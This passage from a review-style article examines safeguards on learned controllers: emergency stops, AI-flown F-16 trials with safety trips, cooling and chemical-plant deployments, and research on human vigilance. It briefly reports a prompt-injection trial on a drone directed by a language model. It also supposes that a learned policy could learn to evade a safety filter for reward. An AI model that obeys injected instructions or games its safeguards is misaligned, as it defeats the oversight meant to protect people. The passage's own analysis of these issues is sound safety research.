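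Ji and colleagues expect more training to move into the real world, where violations do real harm, because situations such as shared control between people and AI are hard to simulate. None of the comparisons of filters and cost limits above included a human supervisor, so they provide no evidence about whether one would notice a fault and intervene in time.

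## Trials on aircraft and robots: backup controllers and emergency stops

The last safeguard on a real machine is usually an emergency stop. It acts on the motors, so it works the same way whatever policy is in control.

Machinery standards define three categories of stop, which Schneider Electric describes in its summary of the emergency-stop standard ISO 13850. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors at once. A category 1 stop uses the motors to brake the machine and cuts the power once it is still. A category 2 stop also brakes the machine but leaves the power on.

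An emergency stop is a function that a person triggers with a single action, while the stop category describes how the machine then comes to rest, as Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* explains. People often confuse the two. The main international and US standards allow only categories 0 and 1 for emergency stops, according to *Stop Categories*, though a Canadian standard also permits category 2. A category 2 stop leaves the motor powered, so the motor could move again while someone is reaching into the machine.

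Electric drives usually perform a category 0 stop with a function called Safe Torque Off. A drive turns a motor by switching current through its windings in a precise pattern. Safe Torque Off blocks the switching signals, so the motor cannot produce torque even if the controller keeps sending commands. For category 1, SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* lists Safe Stop 1. In its timed version, the drive begins braking and a timer triggers Safe Torque Off after a fixed delay, whether or not the motor has stopped.

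Safe Torque Off does not brake the motor, so a saw blade keeps spinning until it coasts to a stop, and a raised load drops unless a mechanical brake holds it. If that brake takes 0.2 seconds to engage, a load in free fall drops about 20 cm first.

Designers keep the stop circuit separate from the control software because the software may be what has failed. If the stop button only sent a message to the computer running the policy, a frozen program could leave a robot arm moving with no way to stop it. The manual for one industrial robot controller, *Protective stop and emergency stop*, describes dedicated safety inputs built to a design class in which no single fault disables the stop. Some are for the emergency stop, and others are for protective stops, which a safeguard such as a gate switch can trigger without anyone pressing a button.

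iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements* summarises the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, as covering emergency, protective and normal stops, and how the robot detects failures in its own safety functions. IBF Solutions notes that the standard now also requires a safety function for normal stops, a requirement it takes from EU machinery law.

### Machines that fall when the power goes off

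An emergency stop that cuts power works well for an arm bolted to the floor, which is harmless once it has stopped and lost power. A walking robot stays upright only by making constant small corrections, so cutting its power makes it fall. *Beyond the Collision*, an article by an industry author in Machine Design, warns that the fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. If a rigid robot 1.7 m tall toppled over, pivoting at its feet, its head would hit the floor at about 7 m/s (25 km/h).

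A category 1 stop suits such a robot better, because the robot can keep its power while it slows down and kneels. But kneeling requires working sensors and motors and software that can balance, so the stop depends on the control system. Engineers can reduce this dependence by having a separate, simpler program carry out the stop, which makes the emergency stop a kind of backup controller. If the robot has already lost its balance, the software can only control how it falls, as the filter in *FAITH* does.

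Standards for humanoid robots are unfinished. In a report on these robots, the engineering association IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when it stands still. The German research institute Fraunhofer IPA (2025) lists ISO 10218 as not covering humanoids, and the standard for service robots as covering them only outside industry. The international standards body ISO circulated a proposal for a new standard, which acknowledged that companies were already using balancing robots in their facilities.

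The new standard, ISO 25785-1, will apply to industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It was still a committee draft in mid-2026. ISO has limited it to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict access, so it will not cover a humanoid in a shop or a home. Until it is final, manufacturers have to use their own risk assessments to work out how these robots can stop safely.

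### A backup controller for fighter pilots

An aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its last automatic defence has to be a backup controller that flies it. The US Air Force has used one, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on its F-16s since 2014. Auto GCAS is a form of run-time assurance, though it supervises human pilots rather than a learned policy.

The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed Auto GCAS with Lockheed Martin, says the system uses GPS, a digital terrain map and data on the aircraft's performance to predict whether a crash is imminent. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, at the last moment the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. The pilot does not have to do anything, but can override the system.

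A rough calculation shows how late a recovery can begin. Suppose an F-16 is diving at 45 degrees at a constant 250 m/s. Levelling off at 5 g takes about five seconds and loses about 450 m of height. If the aircraft starts upside down and needs a second to roll upright, it loses another 180 m, so the recovery has to begin at about 630 m above the ground, plus a safety margin.

If the system acted two seconds earlier, it would add about 350 m of clearance, but it would also interrupt deliberate low flying. Engineers call such an interruption a nuisance. The later the system acts, the less likely the pilot was about to pull up anyway.

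Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle*, measured the trade-off between protection and nuisance in a version of the system that NASA designed and tuned for light aircraft. Protection means detecting and preventing a collision with the ground, and nuisance means any inappropriate intervention or inhibition that the system imposes on the pilot. The system prevented 98.5% of crashes in more than 60,000 simulated emergencies. Using recordings of more than 8,000 real flights, the team calculated that the system would have activated unnecessarily at least once on over 30% of them.

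Most of the unwanted activations happened near airports, where pilots fly towards the ground on purpose. The software was meant to suppress activations close to a runway, but sometimes failed to. Practice emergency landings and touch-and-go exercises, in which the aircraft lands and immediately takes off again, also set it off. Hook and colleagues concluded that this version needed further tuning, although its protection rate alone would have made it look nearly ready.

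Lockheed Martin's undated page credits the fighter version of Auto GCAS with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. In one case, a student pilot training with the Arizona Air National Guard lost consciousness during a high-g manoeuvre. Auto GCAS began the recovery as the jet dived, and the student woke up in time to pull harder. Jackman (2016), in *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, reported a rescue of this kind as the fourth confirmed save.

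These saves are better evidence than an ordinary count of interventions, because an unconscious pilot in a steep dive is very likely to crash. But a list of saves leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. Separately from this count, AFRL estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes. The task is unusually well suited to a backup controller, since the terrain stays still, engineers can map it in advance, and one manoeuvre works nearly everywhere.

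### Learned agents in an F-16

The X-62A, or VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test experimental flight software. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was building AI agents for dogfights (close-range combat between aircraft) in its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) project. In December 2022, developers loaded AI agents into the X-62A and let them fly it over several days, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023).

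One of the developers, the defence company Shield AI, trained agents by reinforcement learning in simulators that ran millions of dogfights a day. According to Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, the best agents moved on to stronger opponents. The company then tested them in a more detailed simulator and on the aircraft's own hardware before any flight.

Most of the safeguards were much older than the agents. According to The Air Current, an aviation news publication, engineers had proven the X-62A's "safety trips" system in the late 1990s. It monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental software, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that after a trip "things still look like they're going bad initially" before they slowly improve. His team left the trips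 unchanged when they installed the AI, and he rated every test as no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

The safety pilots could also disconnect the agent themselves. The rules for calling off an engagement included a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a minimum separation of 1,000 feet from other aircraft.

The team made 21 flights between December 2022 and September 2023, ending with dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the agents began with defensive manoeuvres and progressed to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. An aircraft at that speed covers 2,000 feet in just over a second, so a safety pilot has very little time to react.

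Kohler writes that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. The project's manager told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*) that the pilots had not needed to take control in the earlier flights either. Neither statement covers the automatic trips. Kohler and Shield AI do not say how often the trips disconnected an agent, so we can't tell from their accounts how many dangerous commands the limits caught.

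Officials also withheld the results of the fights, but they reported that the aircraft never broke the norms human pilots follow for safe flight. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) attributes this claim to a DARPA video. According to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024), the school's commandant, James Valpiani, told reporters that trust depended on whether an agent achieved its objectives while complying with those norms.

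### What the team changed between flights

The team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across the 21 flights. Engineers sometimes revised the code within a day, and could load a new version while the jet waited to take off or switch between versions in the air. AFRL credits this speed to the safety trips, which let teams fly a new agent within hours of changing it without raising new questions about airworthiness. With the trips in place, teams could test agents that nobody had yet shown to be safe.

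Two of the changes addressed gaps in training that can make a skilled policy unsafe. The agents regularly beat human pilots in the early simulations, but those simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe, so an agent could win with a turn that would have broken a real F-16. The developers added structural limits before the live flights.

The other fault appeared only in the air, when test pilots found that Shield AI's agent closed in too aggressively while lining up a gunshot. They suggested limiting its closing speed according to its distance from the target, and the engineers built this rule into the training. Shield AI reports that the agent's precision and safety improved immediately. Finding this fault took an experienced pilot in the cockpit who knew what a stable approach feels like, and most industrial machines have no such person on board.

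Twenty-one flights are also too few to establish a low accident rate. Even if all of them had used identical software, 21 flights without a crash would rule out, with 95% confidence, only crash rates above about 13% per flight. The software kept changing, so each version had even less flying time. The flights support the combination of agent, trips and safety pilots, but provide little evidence of how an agent would behave without the trips and pilots.

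The conditions were also favourable. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) is a safety analysis for a planned flight test of a neural-network controller. As is usual in such tests, the testers planned every scenario in advance, scripted some of them, ran each one in simulation first and excluded adversaries. These precautions are sensible for a first flight, but they remove most of the surprises that an opaque policy would meet in service. Valpiani acknowledged in 2024 that there was no route to certifying an aircraft under machine-learned control.

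### From dogfights to live sensors

Flights continued after the first dogfights. Fortune (2024) reported about two dozen similar flights by May 2024 and said that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots in the air.

In autumn 2025, a project called Have Remy flew at least five agents on about six flights to practise evading simulated missiles. According to Aerospace America, Lockheed Martin trained them in simplified simulations with randomised physics, hoping the real aircraft's physics would fall within the range the agents had already experienced. The crew took back control when an agent escaped the missile, was hit, or exceeded a safety limit.

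The agents mostly flew as expected. But one that needed to turn left banked right and pushed the nose down, instead of banking left and pulling back on the stick. The crew floated out of their seats as the jet swung through a wide outside turn into a dive. Fighter pilots do not normally evade missiles this way, and the crew could not have predicted the manoeuvre from the agent's task. A limit on g-force or altitude restricts only how extreme such an unexpected manoeuvre can be.

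The trials had other gaps. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by a military test pilot, notes that the X-62A had not used real-world sensors, flown in contested environments or faced uncooperative adversaries. The first gap has since narrowed. In April 2026, an agent used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept a real aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 such intercepts in eight flights. An infrared sensor can lose its target or pick up the wrong one, so these flights exposed the agent to a source of error that earlier agents had not faced.

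### A filter against a hostile pilot

A safety trip takes control away from the agent completely and ends the test run. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tried a more gradual method on the X-62A in September 2024. Their filter continually predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn, which is its backup manoeuvre. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup's:

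command = (1 − λ)·pilot + λ·backup

The weight λ is close to 0 while the turn would leave plenty of room and rises to 1 as the room runs out. If λ is 0.5, the pilot commands a roll of 40 degrees per second towards a forbidden area, and the backup commands 20 degrees per second away from it, the aircraft rolls towards the area at 10 degrees per second.

A human pilot, rather than a learned agent, flew these tests and deliberately tried to break the limits. Over five flights, the team completed 14 test points involving g-force, an altitude floor and ceiling, and a boundary on the map. In one ten-minute run, the pilot repeatedly tried to break several limits. The aircraft never crossed the boundary or went below the floor.

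Singletary and colleagues count all 14 test points as successes, but the aircraft exceeded the 4 g limit by fractions of a g. The filter capped the commanded g-force, but the real controls overshot the command, which the filter's simplified model did not account for. The model also treated the aircraft as a single point and ignored wind. A lower cap on the command would have left room for the overshoot.

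The filter also had trouble when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit. Control shifted back and forth between the pilot and the backup, which made the aircraft bounce gently up and down. Taking more control from the pilot near the limit would reduce the bouncing, but the team had prioritized leaving the pilot some authority. Near the altitude floor, the filter intervened earlier than necessary.

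A pilot trying to break the rules tests the filter harder than one flying normally, and is a reasonable substitute for a badly behaved policy. But a person can make only a few attacks per flight, whereas a learned policy that gained reward by evading the filter could make far more during training, as KataGo's opponents did.

The filter therefore flew with a human, not with the agents from the 2023 dogfights, which flew with safety trips. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined a related filter with a controller trained by reinforcement learning, but only in a simulator built from X-62A flight data. In April 2026, the test pilot school came closer to combining the two on a real aircraft. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a project that installed another developer's agent on the aircraft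 and tested rules meant to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. It does not report how many interventions or violations occurred.

### Drones at the edge of a fence

Researchers can run riskier tests on small drones because nobody is on board. Before the F-16 flights, Singletary and colleagues put their blending filter on a quadrotor and had a person fly it at a geofence, or virtual wall. The filter brought the quadrotor to a stop from over 100 km/h before it crossed the geofence. The backup manoeuvre was to stop and hover, which an F-16 cannot do.

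*Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) tested safeguards on drones that a language model directs from plain-English instructions. A server between the model and the aircraft checks the model's commands. In one flight, a script sent a command for a drone to fly to a point 30 m outside its geofence. The server rejected the command, and the drone held its position and then landed normally. The researchers also tried a radio kill switch that lets a person override the system on both of their GPS-guided drones.

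In the fence trial, the system rejected the one forbidden command it received, and the fence was not breached. With 95% confidence, a single success rules out only failure rates above 95%. The 14 successful test points on the F-16 were not independent repeats of the same test. If they had been, they would rule out failure rates above about 19%.

In another trial on a real drone, the researchers tried to make the language model misbehave by planting instructions in the material it read, a technique called prompt injection. The model refused and the drone never armed its motors, so the trial did not test whether the server would have stopped a model that obeyed.

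## Industrial deployments: cooling plants, a chemical plant and online platforms

Industry has used learned controllers for much longer than test pilots have, in one case for more than four years. Most of the published accounts come from the companies that built or bought the controllers.

### Google's data centres

In 2018, Google announced that a learned system was directly controlling the cooling in several of its data centres. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) explains that every five minutes the system takes a snapshot of the cooling plant from thousands of sensors and feeds it to neural networks in the cloud. The networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. Among the combinations that satisfy a list of safety limits, the system picks the one with the lowest predicted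 energy use and sends it to the data centre.

Eight mechanisms restrain the system. It discards low-confidence actions, and the chosen action must then pass two checks, one in the cloud against limits set by the operators and one by the data centre's own control system. Software continuously monitors for breaches, and the cloud and the plant communicate constantly. After a breach, the plant automatically switches to a neutral state, with a smooth transfer to prevent sudden changes, and conventional rules are ready to take over. A human operator can override any command. The local check, the conventional rules and the override do not depend on the networks' predictions, but the uncertainty estimate comes from the learned system itself, so a fault in the networks can affect it.

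Google also confined the system to a narrow operating range, accepting smaller energy savings, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Cooling was 12% more efficient than the historical baseline at launch and about 30% more efficient nine months later. Gamble and Gao credit the improvement to the growth in training data from about 12 million examples to over 80 million. But they compared the system with the plants' past performance, so other changes at the data centres could have contributed.

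Even within its narrow range, the policy did things the operators had not expected. In winter, for example, it learned to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* does not count this system as confirmed reinforcement learning, but Luo and colleagues, who include DeepMind and Google staff, describe its core algorithm as similar to BCOOLER's. This classification makes little difference to the safeguards, because neural networks choose the settings either way.

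### The filter in the commercial cooling trials

BCOOLER, the controller that DeepMind, Google and Trane tried at two commercial sites, had a harder task. It had to coordinate several chillers, and demand for cooling changed with the number of people in the buildings. For each upper limit u on a later sensor reading, its filter kept a candidate action only if

μ + ασ ≤ u

Here μ is the average of the ten networks' predictions, σ is their standard deviation, and the team set α to 1. Suppose the water must stay at or below 45°F. An action with an average prediction of 44.6°F and a standard deviation of 0.3°F passes, because the sum is 44.9°F. With a standard deviation of 0.6°F, the sum is 45.2°F and the action fails.

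This margin is fairly thin. If σ matched the networks' true error and the errors followed a bell curve, an action at the edge of what the filter allows would break the limit about 16% of the time. Minimising energy use tends to push actions towards that edge, since warmer water takes less energy to produce. All ten networks were also trained on the same data, so they can make similar wrong predictions, which makes σ small when a large margin is needed.

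BCOOLER met the limits on sensor readings most of the time, about as often as the old rules, the Sequence of Operations. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them. The team compared the two controllers' decisions and found that the old rules had several times taken actions that BCOOLER would have chosen if its limits had not ruled them out. Trane and the team then relaxed those limits.

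Control returned to the old rules when no candidate passed, so overly strict limits reduced the savings but did not leave the plant without a controller. This fallback suits a cooling plant because the old rules can run it indefinitely. The backup controller in an F-16, by contrast, may have only a few seconds to prevent a crash.

### Limits that depend on sensors and units

While preparing the data, the team found sensors that were stuck at one value, gave physically implausible readings, or used different units from the limits. A unit error can disable a limit. If an engineer sets a limit of 45°F but the sensor reports Celsius, the limit takes effect only at 45°C (113°F).

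Luo and colleagues also describe a chiller whose own thermometer read 2°F higher than the one on the main supply pipe. The 45°F limit applied to the main thermometer. BCOOLER learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main reading to 45°F. They present this as a useful correction, and it is one if the main thermometer was accurate. But if that thermometer read 2°F too low, the water was at 47°F and BCOOLER was breaking the limit without any recorded violation.

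The team did not let the learned policy make the decisions with the longest-lasting effects. To protect the equipment, a chiller could not turn on and off more than once every two hours. Switching one off therefore required confidence that the others could cope for that long, but BCOOLER's networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead. So the team wrote rules to choose how many chillers to run and left the other settings to the policy. BCOOLER also did not control the order in which chillers started, which affects wear over several weeks.

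### Measuring the savings

BCOOLER and the old rules ran on alternate days. The team discarded data from the first two hours after each switch to keep one controller's effects out of the other's results, and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It saved most in cool weather and at low load, when the equipment had capacity to spare. The team had tuned the old rules before the trials, so savings at a typical plant might be larger.

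The fallback could also have made BCOOLER look better than it was. If the old rules take over during difficult hours, the policy's results come from easier ones. Comparing hours with similar weather and load removes only part of this bias.

Many building trials have a more basic measurement problem, which is that they test a controller in part of a building without accounting for heat drawn from the rest. In *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, Khabbazi and Kircher (2026) simulate a smart controller that heats one quarter of a building for five cold days. It appears to cut that area's heating cost by $1.83, or 18%, mostly by keeping the area cooler. But the cooler area draws heat from the rest of the building, which adds $1.21 to the cost there. The true saving is $0.62, about a third of the apparent one. Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues (2025)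 reviewed 80 papers on field trials in commercial buildings. In 46 of them, the researchers controlled only part of the building, and none explicitly accounted for this heat flow.

BCOOLER controlled the whole cooling plant, so it avoided that error. However, its reward counted only the plant's energy use. Warmer water can make the fans that distribute cool air use more energy, which the result would not include.

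### A month in an occupied house

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Purdue universities led a smaller trial and described its faults in detail. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) tested two controllers for a month each in the same Indiana house. One was a learned policy, and the other used model predictive control, which plans ahead with a model that engineers have fitted to the house.

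The learned policy cut the heat pump's energy use by 20.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6% to 38.3%. The other controller cut it by 18.1%, with an interval from 4.4% to 30.9%. These intervals overlap too much to show which saved more. The occupants reported discomfort three times under the learned policy, once soon after it started and twice midway through the month. The policy kept the house quite cold on the first day, even though the researchers had trained it beforehand to imitate the existing controller so that it would start safely.

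The policy also updated its model of the house daily. By the end, the model implied that sunshine cooled the building, but the controller still behaved reasonably. It could send only a target temperature to the thermostat, and the manufacturer's software ran the compressor and fans, so a bad model could make the house uncomfortable but could not control the machinery directly. With this arrangement, however, the heat pump sometimes used much more or less power than the policy had planned, which added noise to the data the policy learned from.

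### A chemical plant

ENEOS Materials uses a learned policy to control a distillation column at a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while using as much waste heat as possible. Conventional automatic controllers had failed to do both.

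Most of what is known about the project comes from company staff. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026) reports a talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, at a conference run by Yokogawa, which supplies the AI and sponsored the article.

The companies introduced the policy in stages, first training it in a simulator of the plant. Engineers then checked it against past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred, and against live data. According to Yokogawa (2022), they also asked whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If the engineers found the policy's behaviour hard to explain, they went back to training it.

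The policy then ran for six months with a human in the loop. It recommended valve settings, and operators typed in the ones they accepted. If it made a recommendation every 15 minutes, as often as the operators had adjusted the valves, they would have reviewed about 17,000. Such a review gives engineers evidence from the real plant before the policy can move a valve by itself. But it covers only the conditions of those six months, and the operators' corrections keep the column out of the states that the policy's worst recommendations would have caused.

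In January 2022, the policy took direct control, but according to Sakura, "the AI model was never the only safety barrier". Rule-based limits restricted its commands, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks (automatic devices that block an operation unless certain conditions hold) remained active. Operators could stop the policy and return to conventional control at any time.

The policy ran the column for 35 days, or 840 hours, without a manual takeover or any product that failed its specification. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that operators phoned several times during the run to ask if they could stop the AI. They were nervous because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. The record of no takeovers therefore depends partly on decisions to leave the AI running.

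After a maintenance shutdown, the test continued for almost a year. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the column stayed stable while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, and that it used 40% less steam to maintain the liquid level than under earlier manual control. The saving was not measured against a controller running in the same period. ENEOS Materials then formally adopted the system, and Sakura says it has now run for more than four years without problems related to the model.

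Yokogawa's accounts are hard to reconcile on whether the model changed after a shutdown. In its 2023 announcement, Yokogawa says the same model remained in use after changes to the plant during a routine shutdown, and presents this as a sign of robustness. The later interview page says that a new, more stable version began operating after the shutdown in early 2022. Both can be true if they refer to different shutdowns. If they refer to the same one, the four-year record belongs to a policy that engineers revised after its first 35 days.

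Thirty-five days without a serious failure show, with 95% confidence, only that such failures happen less than about once every 12 days on average. Four years without one lower that limit to about once every 16 months. That is good evidence that the system is dependable in daily use, but serious accidents at a chemical plant must be far rarer.

Yokogawa has since used the same algorithm to control the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes a similar sequence of simulator training, evaluation and a three-phase introduction that kept the plant's existing safety functions. Cook (2025) reports that the plant has used 10–15% less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases, and about 5% less power.

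### Small parts of large platforms

Online companies make far more decisions than a chemical plant, and they can test a change on a fraction of their traffic. But *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* finds that they use learned control only in narrow parts of their existing systems. The table shows four of the survey's examples.

| System | What the policy learns | What remains conventional | Reported gain in live use |
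|---|---|---|---|
| DiDi ride-hailing | The future value of having a driver in each place | The program that matches drivers to passengers every two seconds | 1.3% more income for drivers |
| Alibaba inventory | A target stock level for each product | The formula that turns the target into an order | Goods spend one to two fewer days in stock |
| YouTube video encoding | How strongly to compress each frame | The rest of the video encoder | 4% less data |
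| Meta advertising | A few dozen numbers in a bidding rule | The bidding rule itself | About 0.17% on the company's performance measure |

The typical gain over an established system is about 1 or 2%, according to the survey. Exceptions include the cooling trials and a test at five hotels in Shanghai, where a learned discount policy raised revenue per available room by 11.8%.

A bad policy can do less damage if its role is narrow. If DiDi's policy overestimates the value of a neighbourhood, the matching program may choose a less suitable driver for a trip, but it still sends a driver to a passenger. In a two-week test, drivers' income rose on average across five cities but fell by 0.7% in one of them.

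Alibaba's formula takes the learned target, subtracts the stock on hand and the stock already on its way, and sets the order to the difference if it is positive. This makes the orders easier to understand and speeds up training, but it does not strictly limit them, because the neural network can still produce almost any order by setting a high enough target.

The YouTube policy had to keep each video within a target data rate. In training, each result counted as a win or a loss against the policy's own past results, judged first on how far it exceeded the target and then on picture quality. In tests on recorded videos, two versions of the policy exceeded the target on 16% and 20% of videos, a clear improvement on the standard encoder's 64%. However, this training doesn't guarantee that the policy will stay within the target, and such a failure rate would be unacceptable for pressure in a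 chemical reactor.

Meta discards the neural networks after training and installs only the adjusted numbers in a simple bidding rule, so its system provides little evidence about opaque policies. The company keeps under-trained policies off live traffic because even a slightly poor one can lose millions of dollars within hours. To collect training data, it added small random changes to the existing rule's bids, never moving a bid by more than half. Doing this for two weeks on a fraction of traffic still reduced performance by about 0.5%.

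### Whether the limits explain the good record

The accounts of the physical deployments report no serious accidents. All of these systems had limits, but no operator has published a comparison with an unrestrained policy, so it is unclear whether the limits prevented any accidents.

The cooling trials show that limits affected the policy's actions. BCOOLER raised the water temperature to its limit, and would probably have raised it further to save energy if the limit had not been there. This is reasonable evidence that limits kept the buildings comfortable, but not that they prevented an accident.

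Luo and colleagues do not report how often the old rules had to take over, and the accounts of the ENEOS column do not include how often its rule-based limits changed a command. These counts would be useful evidence. The companies have also not published the share of recommendations that operators rejected during the six months of human approval, or the operators' reasons. That information could be even better evidence, because it would indicate what the policy might have done by itself.

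The closest thing to a live test of a looser limit comes from YouTube's video recommender. It learns from records of what earlier systems showed people, and it gives extra weight to choices that the new policy would make more often than those systems did. Engineers capped this weight at about 20 times normal. When they raised the cap to about 148 times, viewing time fell by 0.52%, which shows that a limit can improve performance as well as safety. But the cap applies only during training and doesn't block any action, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a company removed a safety filter.

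The good record may also reflect the choice of tasks. ENEOS Materials looked for a process that had a clear objective and useful data, and that operators were already adjusting by hand. According to the survey, successful deployments generally involve frequent decisions, mistakes that are limited and reversible, and an established system to fall back on. The survey found no confirmed deployments in healthcare and only tests on historical data in finance. Where mistakes are limited and reversible, a policy without limits might also go years without a serious accident. The ENEOS policy had also been through extensive checks, which may have contributed more to its good behaviour than the limits on its commands did.

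### Failures that nobody publishes

Companies have more reason to announce successes than failures. Suppose 20 plants try a learned controller, 15 abandon it after problems, and only the other five publish their results. All the published results would be good, even though most attempts failed.

Early results can also be unrepresentative. In a 2024 pilot with a hand-picked tenth of its international products, Alibaba's inventory policy cut the time goods spent in stock by 9.5 days. When the company extended the policy to all its international products in 2025, the reduction was one day. The choice of products probably explains part of the gap, although the company measured the two results differently and a later year-on-year comparison found a larger reduction of 20%. In an earlier Alibaba project, a bidding policy increased sales per unit of advertising cost by 35% for ten advertisers who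 were not competing for the same keywords, but by 6% with a thousand competing advertisers.

Mulayim and colleagues report the problems with the house trial, including the complaints, the cold first day and the implausible model. They also report that the learning method they first planned to use proved unworkable, so they had to modify it substantially before the trial. A company with the same results could have announced only the 20.9% energy saving, so company announcements may leave out similar problems.

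Withdrawn deployments would help correct this bias, but they are hard to find. The clearest example is Project Bonsai, Microsoft's service for training industrial controllers by reinforcement learning. When Microsoft opened it to the public, it promoted the service's use by the chemicals business of SCG, a Thai industrial group. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts Industrial Metaverse Team* (2023) lists preventing runaway overheating in chemical processes among Bonsai's uses, and reports that Microsoft had laid off a team of about 100 people linked to the project. Greener's *Microsoft Shuts Down Industrial Metaverse AI Projects* describes Bonsai's closure as part of a wider retreat from Microsoft's industrial metaverse plans. Such a business decision is not evidence that the controllers were unsafe, but it leaves no public record of how often they failed or how often their safeguards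 stopped them.

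## Experiments on people who supervise automated systems

The ENEOS operators had an override, but that does not show they would have used it in time. Psychologists have studied how well people supervise machines for decades, mostly with automation much simpler than a learned policy.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automating an industrial process can make the operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the operator with the rest, which usually includes handling abnormal conditions. The operator therefore spends most of the time watching a system that rarely fails, a job Bainbridge called "very boring but very responsible". She knew of one automated plant where the night shift switched to manual control unless managers were present.

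An experienced operator can move a process to a new target level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has only been watching may perform like a novice when a fault demands more skill than usual. The operator also needs to know the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who must intervene within a minute can't do this.

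Checking the automation is difficult too. If a computer decides faster and uses more information than a person can, as BCOOLER did, the person can judge only whether the results look acceptable. A good controller can also mask a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large.

Bainbridge suspected that early automated plants were relying on skills their supervisors had learned as manual operators, and that later generations would lack those skills. She concluded that the most reliable systems may need the most operator training. She argued from examples and earlier research, and later experiments support some parts of her argument better than others.

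### Watching for rare failures

According to Bainbridge, even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. She based this on experiments that Norman Mackworth began in the 1940s, in which Royal Air Force observers watched a clock hand for two hours and reported when it jumped two positions instead of one. They missed more jumps after the first 30 minutes. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *Underload on the Road* says most of the decline happens in the first 15 minutes. *The Sustained Attention Paradox* cites research in which trained lifeguards got worse at spotting drowning swimmers within 10 minutes, whatever their experience.

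Klein and Feltmate (2025) explain in *The vigilance decrement* that detections can fall because the watcher has become worse at telling a signal from normal activity, or because the watcher now needs stronger evidence before reporting one.

In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) analysed the decisions of 360 experts who examined mammograms from more than a million women in their regular work. The share of cancers the experts found did not fall over 200 consecutive cases, which took most of them more than two hours. False alarms became rarer, and the share of women recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues found only four earlier studies of vigilance in real workplaces, with mixed results. In one of them, baggage screeners who worked for up to an hour and chose their own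 breaks caught as many simulated threats as screeners limited to 20 minutes.

Only about 1% of the women had cancer, so rare targets alone are not enough to cause a decline. But the experts set their own pace and made a decision about every case. A person watching an automated car or a cooling plant has to follow the machine's pace and may have nothing to decide for hours.

The psychologist Peter Hancock has argued that the vigilance decrement is largely a product of laboratory design. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* replies that drivers supervising automated cars also get worse at detecting critical events over time. In the simulator study *Mind the road*, however, responses to hazards slowed slightly under partial automation and stayed stable in manual driving, but neither time nor driving mode had a significant effect overall.

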